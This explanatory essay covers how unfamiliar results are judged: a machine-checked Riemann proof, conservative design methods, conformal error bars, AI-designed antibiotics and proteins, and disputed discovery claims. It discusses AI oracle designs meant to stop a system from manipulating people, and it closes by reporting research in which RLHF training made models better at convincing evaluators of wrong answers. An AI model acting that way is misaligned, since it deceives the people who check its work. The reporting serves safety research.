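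The outline of the argument is now fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, with one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, those sums would exceed the limit. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros with real part less than ½, apart from those at −2, −4 and so on.

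People can follow the last two steps, but the estimate remains obscure. It uses chains of about √x operations called theta lifts for sums of length x, and Rubinstein's thirteen unproved hypotheses all serve to establish it. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, credits Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide, and also does not derive the estimate. After two weeks, experts could explain why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but could not yet explain in ordinary mathematical language why the estimate is true. Mathematicians are trying to understand it. On 1 December, hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

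The certificate makes this work safer, because someone who spends months on an unverified proof may find an error on page 900 and have little to show for it. Rubinstein could take some steps from the Lean code without proving them, knowing that they hold, and explain the rest first. Verification used to come after experts had understood the argument, but here it came first and gave them a reason to start studying it.

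If Alpöge had followed Tao's rule and waited until he could give a proper talk, the first public version would have been much easier to read. Sernau works at Anthropic and could have shortened the proof before the release. But Rubinstein and Holtz work elsewhere and could start only once the proof was public. Releasing a verified proof early seems reasonable if the author says plainly that nobody understands it yet, which Alpöge did.

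### Oracles that give only checkable answers

Long before Lean proofs of this size existed, people who worried about dangerous AI systems proposed releasing only answers that a checker had approved. Arbital describes a provability oracle, an AI system that searches for proofs in standard set theory and has a simple, trusted program check whatever it finds. People learn only that the theorem has a proof. They don't see the proof or any other text, so the system has no opportunity to persuade them.

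This output envelope, like the consequence-based limits that engineers set for aircraft, doesn't depend on familiarity, so a proof by a new method passes as easily as a textbook one. A report that a theorem is proved can be false only if the checker or the statement is faulty. The system's only choice is whether to report a theorem it could prove, so people can infer very little when it reports nothing.

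Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). People write a short list of possible answers, and the system picks one. A choice from a list of 1,024 carries at most 10 bits of information, which leaves little room for manipulation. The oracle can answer questions unrelated to proofs, such as which of several designs will work best, but it cannot give an answer that people failed to list. If someone had asked it for the origin of the elliptic-curve seeds and listed only joke phrases, it could not have named the random number generator.

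The standard objection to such systems is that they are safe because they do so little. Arbital's version is that nobody could see how to save the world by learning that some theorem has a proof. The Riemann result partly answers this by showing that a single checked bit can be very useful in mathematics. A provability oracle that reported only "proved" for the Riemann hypothesis would have made thousands of conditional results unconditional and established Robin's inequality.

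The oracle would also have withheld the Lean code, leaving people with nothing to explain. Sernau, Rubinstein and Holtz all worked from that code or from each other's accounts of it. A looser design could release the proof as well. That gives a system more room to hide something harmful, but the communities that certified Alpöge's proof dealt with one such risk by running their final checks on an exported copy that could not execute as a program.

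Releasing the checked object itself also helps outside pure mathematics. Con-leche is a working program with a proof that its method never accepts a contradiction, and a one-bit oracle could not have delivered the program. A developer could request other software the same way, by specifying what the program must do and accepting only code that comes with a proof that it meets the specification. But the proof covers only the specification. A program that sorts a list correctly could also send a copy of the list to a stranger if the specification doesn't forbid it.

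Arbital's objection therefore still has force for its original purpose. Most of what people want from a powerful system, such as a safe drug or a sound policy, can't yet be stated as a theorem. A proof can show that a molecule has some property in a mathematical model, but not that the model matches a patient's body.

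## How are new molecules and materials judged when only experiment can settle the matter?

To learn whether a new drug works in a body, someone has to make it and test it. Like a proof checker, an experiment can confirm an answer that nobody understands. It can show that a compound kills bacteria in a dish even if no chemist can explain why. But experiments cost money, cover only the conditions tested and sometimes go wrong. Chemists can score a hundred million molecules by computer and test perhaps a hundred, so a cautious limit mostly affects which candidates reach the laboratory.

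### The applicability domain

Chemists trust a predictive model within its applicability domain, which *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) defines as the range of inputs where predictions should be reliable. They can set the boundary by measuring how far a new molecule is from the training data, by looking at how those data are distributed, or by asking an expert. The principles the OECD adopted in 2004 for validating such models call for a defined domain, because regulators sometimes accept a prediction in place of an animal test.

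Tanimoto similarity is a common measure of how close two molecules are. It is the number of structural features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. A chemist uses a novelty filter when they trust predictions only for molecules with a similarity of at least 0.4 to a molecule in the training data.

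Suppose that adding an amount x of hardener gives a glue a strength of 3x − x². A chemist who doesn't know this formula has measured only amounts between 0 and 1. The best straight line through the measurements is 2x + 1/6, which is within 0.17 of the true strength throughout that range. At x = 3, the line predicts a strength of about 6.2, but the actual strength is 0.

The strongest possible glue has x = 1.5 and a strength of 2.25, while the strongest in the measured range has a strength of 2. A chemist who stays within that range misses the best recipe, but extrapolating along the line as far as possible produces a glue that doesn't stick.

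Valuable candidates are often near or beyond the edge of the data designers have, because designers want something better than anything in it. For antibiotics, another reason is that bacteria that resist one drug often resist its close relatives, so a molecule that resembles a known antibiotic may be useless as a medicine even if it is a safe prediction.

The limits of where a model can be trusted are also imprecise. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes domain tests that remove many unreliable predictions about materials, but it calls all such limits approximate and expects no method to perfectly separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

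### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar designs

A designer can replace the hard boundary with a penalty that grows with distance. For the glue, suppose the designer subtracts c(x − 1)² from the predicted strength whenever x is above 1, and considers no amount above 3:

| Penalty c | Recipe chosen (x) | True strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.09 |
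| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 |

A moderate penalty finds the best glue, but the designer can't see the last column without making the glue and testing it.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, built a method that learns where to apply the penalty. It works from a fixed dataset of past experiments, for cases where new ones are expensive, as with proteins, or dangerous, as with aircraft. During training, the method takes designs from the dataset and improves them for 50 small steps according to the current model. These improved designs are the ones the model is most likely to overrate, so training lowers their predicted scores. It also raises the predictions for the dataset's own designs, so that the model doesn't become gloomy about everything. The full training objective is to minimize

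½ × (average squared error on the data) + α × (average prediction for improved designs − average prediction for designs in the dataset).

After training, the designer starts from the best known design and changes it over 50 steps to raise the model's predicted score. If α is too small, the model still overrates strange designs, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the dataset. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the model does not on average overrate the designs this search finds.

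Tests of the conservative method covered seven tasks, including the design of superconductors, DNA sequences and the shapes of simulated robots. On one robot task, a search with no penalty scored 0.293, well below the 0.565 of the best robot already in the dataset, because the search had found designs that the model overrated. The conservative method was the only one to beat the dataset's best design on every task. Its average rescaled score was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method.

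Caution may have lowered the score on one task, which was to find a sequence of eight DNA letters that a certain protein binds strongly. The conservative method scored 0.945 and the ordinary search 0.977. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the model's predictions may also have been accurate enough far from the data that caution wasn't needed. In three of the seven tasks, a second learned model supplied the "true" scores, so nobody checked those designs in a laboratory. Each score is also the best of 128 proposed designs, which makes it useful to a team that can run 128 tests but not to a team that can run only one.

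### Error bars on designs the model chose

A designer can state how wrong a prediction might be instead of lowering it. Conformal prediction does this using past errors. Suppose a model has predicted the brightness of 99 proteins it did not train on, and the 90th smallest error was 0.3. If a 100th protein is drawn the same way as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. Its true brightness is therefore within 0.3 of the prediction at least 90% of the time.

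This reasoning fails for a protein that the model selected for its high prediction, because the optimizer's curse makes such predictions too high on average. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, correct for this by giving each protein x a weight:

w(x) = (probability that the design procedure proposes x) / (probability that x appears in the training data).

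Errors on proteins that the design procedure favours then count for more. Designers can often calculate both probabilities, since they chose the design procedure and often know how the training sequences arose. The full method also accounts for how slightly different training data would have changed the model's proposed designs.

The weights can also show that the past data are not enough to support a useful error bar. If the 99 past proteins have a weight of 1 each and the new design has a weight of more than 11, the design accounts for over 10% of the total weight. No finite error bar can then guarantee 90% coverage, so the method returns an infinite one.

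Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 fluorescent proteins whose brightness other researchers had already measured, so they could check any design against its true value. They trained on 96 to 384 of the proteins and chose designs with probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness). The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with a larger λ corresponding to a weaker penalty for departing from familiar designs. At λ = 6, a protein whose predicted brightness is one unit higher is about 400 times as likely to be chosen. The error bars contained the true value between 90% and 92.4% of the time, so they were valid and hardly wider than necessary. However, when λ was high and data were scarce, many of them covered the entire range of possible brightness and so were of no use to a designer.

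A second test used more than eight million measured sequences of the protein shell of a virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Almost no designs had infinite error bars up to λ = 4, but more than 17% did by λ = 7. The average true quality of the designs kept rising with λ, so the setting with the most infinite error bars also had the best designs on average. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest a λ of 4 or 5 as a reasonable balance, giving up some quality for predictions that people can rely on.

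The 90% guarantee is an average over all designs, so it would still hold if the error bars were right for nearly every ordinary design and wrong for most of the strangest ones. A 90% error bar is therefore weaker evidence about a particular unfamiliar molecule than it sounds.

### Hit rates for antibiotics and proteins

A hit rate is the share of tested candidates that work. Stokes, Yang and colleagues measured one in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020). They trained a model on 2,335 molecules that they had tested on the bacterium *E. coli*. About 5% of these molecules stopped the bacterium from growing. The model then ranked about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates, and the team tested the top 99. One of the hits was halicin, originally a candidate for treating diabetes, which later worked as an antibiotic in infected mice.

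In a second search, through 107 million molecules, the team looked for new structures. They tested 23 molecules that scored well and had a similarity below 0.4 to every known antibiotic. An ordinary novelty filter, which rejects unfamiliar molecules, would have blocked all 23 at the same threshold, including the eight that worked.

Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues went further in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic discovery* (2025), using AI to design molecules that no catalogue contained. They too removed candidates that resembled existing antibiotics. Their tightest limit was synthesis, because suppliers could make only two of the 80 designs against gonorrhoea that the team offered them. One of those two worked in infected mice, as did another design against MRSA, a drug-resistant staph infection.

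In 2026 the company Basecamp Research announced a much higher success rate with EDEN, a model that designs antibiotic peptides, which are short protein chains. Compare the Cloud's *Basecamp Research brings antibiotic and vaccine AI models to Claude* reports that 97% of the peptides were active against priority pathogens in the laboratory. AAP's *Basecamp Research brings EDEN's antibiotic and vaccine design models to Claude Science* reports that one of them, EDEN-7, worked about as well as a last-line antibiotic in infected mice, without further refinement after the model produced it. Peptides are a favourable case because many short, positively charged chains damage bacterial membranes. It is usually harder to find one that spares human cells and survives in the blood.

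Language models can now design proteins too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding across five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to these targets. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test (凤凰网, *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*, 2026). In a second experiment, the researchers redesigned the sequences of existing antibodies, including the loops that grip a target.

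| Candidates | Successes | Hit rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked existing drugs, 2020 | 51 of 99 | 52% | Stopped *E. coli* from growing |
| Molecules unlike known antibiotics, 2020 | 8 of 23 | 35% | Stopped at least one kind of bacteria |
| AI-designed antibiotics, 2025 | 7 of 24 | 29% | Selectively stopped bacteria |
| GPT-6.2's small proteins, 2026 | 35 of 322 | 11% | Bound the target |
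| Redesigned antibody loops, 2026 | 128 of 182 | 70% | Bound the target |
| Redesigned antibody fragments, 2026 | 179 of 272 | 66% | Still bound the target |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But within each research programme, candidates closer to something known succeeded more often. OpenAI's two experiments show the largest gap, between 11% for new proteins and about 70% for new versions of old ones. A filter that required at least a 50% chance of success would have passed the antibody designs and blocked all 322 small proteins, including the 35 that bound.

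The 11% hit rate covers only the designs that remained after specialized models had discarded others. Nobody knows how many of the discarded designs would have bound. False rejections are usually hard to count, but here a laboratory could estimate them by testing a random sample of the rejects. Stokes and colleagues did something similar when they tested the 63 lowest-ranked drugs and found that only two worked.

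The hit rate also varies with the target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 hits for the easiest target, 8, 5 and 3 for the next three, and 1 for the hardest. If the designs were split evenly among the targets, the hit rates ran from 28% to under 2%. At those rates, ten designs would give about a 96% chance of at least one hit on a target like the easiest, but a target like the hardest would need about 190 designs for a 95% chance. This variation also makes it hard to interpret the 19% figure that 凤凰网 quotes from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model.

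Binding is only the first requirement for a protein. oaoage notes that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later, and a protein that binds its target perfectly may still have no useful effect on it.

### Disputed claims about new crystals

An antibiotic succeeds if it kills bacteria, whether or not the molecule is new. In materials science, two well-known AI projects claimed to have found new materials, and that novelty proved harder to check.

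Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the first, a system called GNoME, in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023). GNoME looks for stable crystals, meaning those whose atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into a mixture of other known compounds. It found about 2.2 million candidates that looked stable against earlier databases, and about 380,000 still did once the team compared the candidates with one another. Quantum-mechanical calculations confirmed over 80% of its predictions, but this hit rate involved no laboratory tests. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the crystals, which is encouraging, but this doesn't give an experimental hit rate, because hardly anyone had tried to make the rest.

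In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reported little evidence that Google's list of predicted materials contained compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were trivial adaptations of known materials, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium, which few people could ever use. They had not found anything strikingly novel, though they expected a list that long to include something that was. Google told the news site 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its own paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted materials that scientists had made. The two positions are compatible, because Google was defending its predictions of stability, while Cheetham and Seshadri were mainly asking whether a stable crystal is worth calling a discovery.

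The second dispute is about what a laboratory made. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to mix powders, heat them and identify the product from how it scatters X-rays. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the results, counting 43 claimed successes, and concluded that none was a new material. The most common problem was disorder. Each element in a predicted crystal has its own positions in the lattice, but in a real crystal two similar elements may share positions at random, often forming an alloy that chemists already know. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds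 of the products were probably known materials of this kind. They also found the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that it aimed to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can do, and granted that a human could analyse the patterns better. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did make dozens of powders without help, but it does less to justify the word "novel".

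The A-Lab's predictions and the experiments meant to check them shared an assumption that the crystals were ordered. The software identified each product partly by using patterns calculated from the predicted crystals, all of which were ordered. The experiments were therefore not an independent test, and were unlikely to catch the error of treating a disordered product as ordered. A novelty filter would have gone wrong in the same way. If its reference set lists an alloy as disordered and a new entry describes the same alloy as ordered, the filter treats a difference between two descriptions as a difference between two substances.

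### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

A novelty claim can also fail because the earlier work isn't in any database. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported that the company's agents had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR, now the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool, was also first noticed as an odd set of repeats in bacterial DNA.

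Biologists normally search sequence data with programs that look for features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that these programs miss any anomaly the chosen features don't cover. A human expert can notice such an anomaly but can't read billions of sequences. In their study, about 950 copies of Claude searched for 21 hours and collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One agent read the DNA beside a known enzyme and noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats, about 200 letters each, next to a partner gene.

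In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats become separate short pieces of RNA when the virus infects a cell. The system therefore seems to do something, but nobody knows what, and there is no evidence that it edits genes. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports one biologist's complaint that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does.

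Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says the pattern was not new either. Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, CNN, 2026) quotes Mestre calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as that unpublished work. *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) reports that Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic denies that it learned from Mestre's conversations.

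Outsiders can't yet compare the two bodies of work, so it remains unclear who found the pattern first. The dispute has little bearing on whether the pattern exists, which anyone can check in the DNA. If the two groups found it independently, their agreement makes it more credible that the pattern is worth studying. But the dispute undermines the claim that nobody had seen the pattern before. No search of published work could have established that claim, because the only known counterexample was in a private account.

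### When a low hit rate is good enough

If a failed test harms nobody, a candidate is worth testing whenever its chance of success is greater than c/V, where c is the cost of the test and V is the value of a success. OpenAI's small proteins took about nine tests for each one that bound, so testing paid off if a binder was worth more than nine times the cost of one test. A binder that could lead to a new medicine probably is worth that much, and a laboratory can run hundreds of these tests at once. A strict filter here would save a little money but lose most of the binders. Even the hardest target, which yielded only one binder, may have been worth the effort, because one is enough to start from.

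The calculation changes when a laboratory can run only a few tests. If each test takes a year and the laboratory can run only one at a time, a team that tries unfamiliar designs with an 11% chance of success waits about nine years on average for its first success, while a team that tries familiar designs with a 70% chance waits less than a year and a half. The unfamiliar design is then the better choice only if its success would be worth more than about six times as much as the familiar one's. When the laboratory can run many tests, the team can try both. Penalties and error bars therefore matter most in work like aircraft design, where nobody can build and test 322 candidates.

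When a failed test can hurt someone, that harm also counts, and the release rule may require near certainty. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London took TGN1412, an antibody that activated the immune system in a way no earlier drug had. The dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that had been safe in animals. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam et al., 2006) reports that all six became critically ill with organ failure within a day, but survived.

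The volunteers were outside the applicability domain of the animal tests. Later research found that the human immune cells responsible for the volunteers' reaction carry the protein that TGN1412 attaches to, while the same type of cell in the monkeys lacks it. Nobody had known to check for this difference, and more tests on the same monkeys would not have revealed it.

A ban on unfamiliar drugs would have prevented the accident, but also every new class of medicine. The volunteers had received their doses about ten minutes apart, so all six had the drug before the first fell seriously ill. An expert group that the British government set up afterwards recommended giving such drugs to one person at a time, with a period of observation before the next dose. That rule would probably have spared five of the six volunteers, and it would have delayed a good drug by only a few days.

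## How should a system present a claim that falls outside the envelope?

A new drug can take months to test, and a strange proof can take mathematicians just as long to digest. In the meantime, someone has to decide what to tell the people who could use the answer. Take an invented antibiotic that doctors customarily give at 200 to 400 mg a day. A hospital's AI system calculates that one patient, now on 400 mg, needs 900 mg. It can respond in four ways:

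| Response | What the doctor reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing about the higher dose | If the answer is right, the patient stays on too little |
| Release without comment | "Give 900 mg a day" | It looks like any routine recommendation |
| A weaker claim | "400 mg a day may be too little" | It leaves open how much would be enough |
| Release with its status marked | The 900 mg figure, with its evidence and a way to test it | It takes longer to read, and the doctor may misread it |

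Most filters block the claim and return nothing. This makes sense when the claim itself is dangerous, such as an attack on a cipher that banks still use, though even then a few trusted people can examine the answer in private. In most other cases, blocking the claim wastes a right answer. The doctor also can't tell whether the system found nothing or the filter blocked its answer.

If a system releases a claim outside the envelope without comment, readers may assume it has good grounds for the claim. That assumption is less safe the more often the model guesses when it lacks such grounds.

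Suppose that two models each answer 50 out of 100 factual questions correctly. On the other 50, the first gives 30 wrong answers and the second gives 2, and both respond "I don't know" to the rest. An answer from the first model is therefore right 63% of the time, and an answer from the second is right 96% of the time. But a model that seldom guesses also withholds some guesses that would have turned out right, and on an unsolved problem such a guess may be the best answer available.

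### Weakening an answer until it is probably right

Conformal prediction, the method that put error bars on designed proteins, also works on text. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) starts from the fact that a vaguer answer is true in more circumstances, so making an answer vaguer is like widening an error bar. For example, Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, so "Kentucky" is also a correct answer to where he was born.

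Their method, conformal factuality, removes claims from an answer until the rest meets a target accuracy:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and scores how reliable each one seems.
2. People check the answers to n test questions. For each question, the method finds the lowest cutoff above which every claim is correct.
3. It sorts these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate.
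4. It deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below this cutoff, and merges what remains.

With 49 test questions and α = 0.2, the method uses the 40th cutoff. By the same reasoning as for the proteins, there is at least an 80% chance that everything left in the answer to a new question is correct, provided the question comes from the same source as the test questions. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 test questions. With fewer, the method can only return an empty answer.

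Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on GPT-4, with 50 questions for each of three tasks. The share of biographies without errors rose from about 25% to 80%, but the filter removed roughly half the claims. On questions that people typed into Google, the share of fully correct answers rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, the gain was similar and the filter removed a tenth of the claims.

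Deleting claims works less well when they depend on each other. GPT-4 had to simplify i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It took the middle term to be i instead of −i and got 3i. The filter removed the mistakes, which left two correct steps and no solution. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) raises this general problem and proposes steering the model toward answers that are reliable as a whole instead of cutting pieces out afterwards.

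Unusual claims are also the most likely to be removed. The best practical scoring method in the GPT-4 tests was to generate five more answers and count how many repeated the claim. This works well for catching an invented birth date, but a new idea may also appear only once. In its first attempts on the AES cipher, Claude always reported that there was nothing easy to find, so this scoring would have favoured that report over the attack Claude found later.

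The guarantee is also weakest for such claims, because it assumes that new questions resemble the test questions. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the cutoff using claims written by GPT-4. When they applied it to another model's claims, accuracy could fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar falsehoods to the test questions brought accuracy back to the target but left many more answers empty. The usual measure of accuracy counts an empty answer as correct, so a filter can meet a strict target by deleting every claim.

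A system can also make a claim less specific instead of deleting it, which *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) calls selective abstraction. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) give the example of a model that usually answers 2020 when asked when Brexit happened, but sometimes answers 2019 or 2016. Their method starts with the most common answer, adds the nearest alternatives until the group is large enough to meet the target, and writes a claim covering them all, such as "in 2019 or 2020". On this view, silence is the vaguest possible claim, since it rules nothing out. A small model trained this way was more accurate than GPT-4o on a hard set of factual questions, though the scoring didn't penalize vagueness.

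A weaker claim is more likely to be true, but it can be harder to check. "The elliptic-curve seeds came from a random number generator" is safer than "the generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997", but only the exact time gave Valsorda something to run. When a discovery comes with a certificate, weakening the claim means losing the certificate.

### What a marked claim should contain

The system should keep a marked claim precise and add what readers need to use it, including how the claim was verified and what nobody has checked. "Checked" could mean that the same model reread its answer, a proof checker accepted it, or a laboratory tested it, and these give very different levels of assurance. The unchecked part might be the definitions in a Lean proof or a molecule's effect on human cells.

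The stated confidence should come from a track record on similar questions. A percentage alone is ambiguous. As Jiang and colleagues point out, "an 80% chance" may describe only the model's own confidence, not how often such answers are right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots and found more interpretations. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to.

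The system has to report its accuracy on similar questions because an overall average hides the unusual cases. The dosing system may have been right in 98% of 10,000 recommendations but in only 31 of the 40 that went far outside the customary range. The second figure is the relevant one, but it is uncertain because so few cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 88%. If there have been no similar cases, the system should report that instead of a number.

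The system should next present the easiest test that could refute the claim. Supporting references are a poor substitute. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, but also experiments in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. A test that could refute the claim is harder to fake than a citation, and a busy reader is more likely to run it if it is easy.

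The system should also explain why its claim is unusual. Under Arbital's proposal to flag non-conservative steps, a user learns that a step is unusual but not why. An answer may be unusual because the system had new data, because it combined known facts in a new way, because the usual range came from different cases, or because somebody mistyped a number. The user would check for mistakes in a different place in each case. The claim that nobody has found the result before is separate and needs its own evidence, as the dispute over the CRISPR-like enzyme system showed.

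Finally, the system should present the claim separately from any advice to act on it. A reader may accept that a dose is probably right and still want a test before giving it, because acting on a wrong answer does much more harm than investigating one.

The model that produced the answer shouldn't fill in all of this, because it might bury the one surprising claim deep in a long answer or rate its own answer too highly. Ordinary software can calculate the track record from logged results, and whoever ran a check can record what it covered.

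### One dose, presented twice

The hospital system could present its answer like this:

> I am 95% confident that this patient needs 900 mg a day. Several published studies support higher doses in severe infections. Increase the dose today.

The doctor can't tell what the 95% measures or whether the studies involved patients like this one. The message omits that 900 mg is more than twice the customary maximum, and it offers no way to check the claim other than giving the dose.

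The better version uses the fact that the average level of a drug in the blood is the dose per hour divided by the clearance, which is the volume of blood cleared of the drug each hour. A typical patient clears 4 litres an hour, so 400 mg a day gives a level of 400/(24 × 4), or about 4.2 mg per litre. The system estimates that this patient clears 9 litres an hour. The same dose would then give only 1.9 mg per litre, and it would take 900 mg a day to reach 4.2.

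> This patient probably clears the drug more than twice as fast as usual. If so, reaching the normal blood level would take 900 mg a day, which is outside the customary range of 200 to 400 mg. That range comes from patients with ordinary kidney function, but a mistyped weight or kidney test would also produce this answer. Separate software repeated the arithmetic, but nobody has measured the drug in this patient's blood. In 40 earlier cases of this kind, blood tests supported the system's estimate 31 times. The cheapest test is to measure the blood level on the present dose. About 1.9 mg per litre would support the claim, and about 4.2 would refute it. The recommendation is to order this test, not to give 900 mg.

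The blood test doesn't require anyone to take the unusual dose. If the doctor followed the first message and the patient's clearance was normal, the level would rise to 9.4, more than twice what it should be. Going by the track record, that would happen to 9 in 40 patients. A 78% chance of being right is enough to justify a blood test, but far too low to justify a dose that does 99 times as much harm when it's wrong as good when it's right.

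Suppose the blood test supports 95% of correct estimates and 1% of wrong ones. A supportive result then raises the odds that the estimate is correct from 31:9 to about 327:1, a probability of 99.7%. The doctor can be fairly sure about the clearance, but still has to consider whether 900 mg might do harm that doesn't depend on the blood level.

### Labels for AI mathematics

A headline announcing that AI has proved a theorem doesn't separate how much the AI did from how much the theorem matters. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a scale of AI autonomy from 0 to 5 for all of science. At level 0, the AI performs only the calculations and searches that people request. At level 3, it chooses and runs experiments on a question that people have set, and at level 4 it comes up with subsidiary questions within a broad field. The paper proposes reporting autonomy separately from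 scientific significance, reliability and risk, because a system can work alone on something trivial or supply one decisive idea in a project that people run.

Other proposals use different categories. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematics and machine learning, also has a level 4, its highest, but there the researcher brings the idea and outlines the plan, and the agent works on it for hours or days. The researcher must still verify that the result is correct and original. "Level 4" therefore means little unless the label includes the name of its scale. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) divides research in information theory into four stages and deliberately avoids rating importance or assigning credit.

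Autonomy is easier to label than significance on the day of release, because the people involved know what they did and can publish the records. Significance may take years to settle and can change suddenly. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that nine of the supposedly open Erdős problems Aletheia worked through had already been solved in obscure papers. A significance label should therefore include a date and the name of whoever judged it.

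Neither label shows whether a proof is right. The Riemann release would get the highest significance rating, but only because it also passed the Lean checks. An unchecked proof of the same theorem with the same labels would probably be wrong.

### Do readers respond to the marks?

The evidence that marking claims helps is fairly weak. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people chatbot answers on gardening, mathematics and medicine, with different displays of confidence or sources, or with no display. The displays slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the display. In a separate survey of 1,000 American users, most said they verified answers at least some of the time, but mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting sources,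 not by looking at the AI's stated confidence.

More detail about uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions each, along with AI answers that were wrong half the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no scores. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, though the questions may have been too hard.

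*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but did not make them more accurate. They rejected right answers along with wrong ones. Hedging may not even lower trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which stating a medium level of uncertainty increased trust.

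The same review of hedging offers some support for using track records. It describes work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but that the accuracy they had observed mattered more to whether they accepted them. None of these experiments tried a mark that names a cheap test, or gave experts a claim beyond current knowledge, so the case for the fuller mark rests mostly on reasoning. A hospital could test the fuller mark by showing doctors both messages about the antibiotic, when the estimate is right and when it is wrong, and counting how many order the blood test.

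### When training or selection misleads the reader

A system may also learn to write marks that win approval, because many developers train models by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge answers from models before and after such training. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, even though nobody had asked them to deceive. People's false positive rate, meaning how often they accepted wrong answers, rose by 24.1% on questions about a long text and by 18.3% on programming problems. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* showed that using AI judges doesn't remove the problem.

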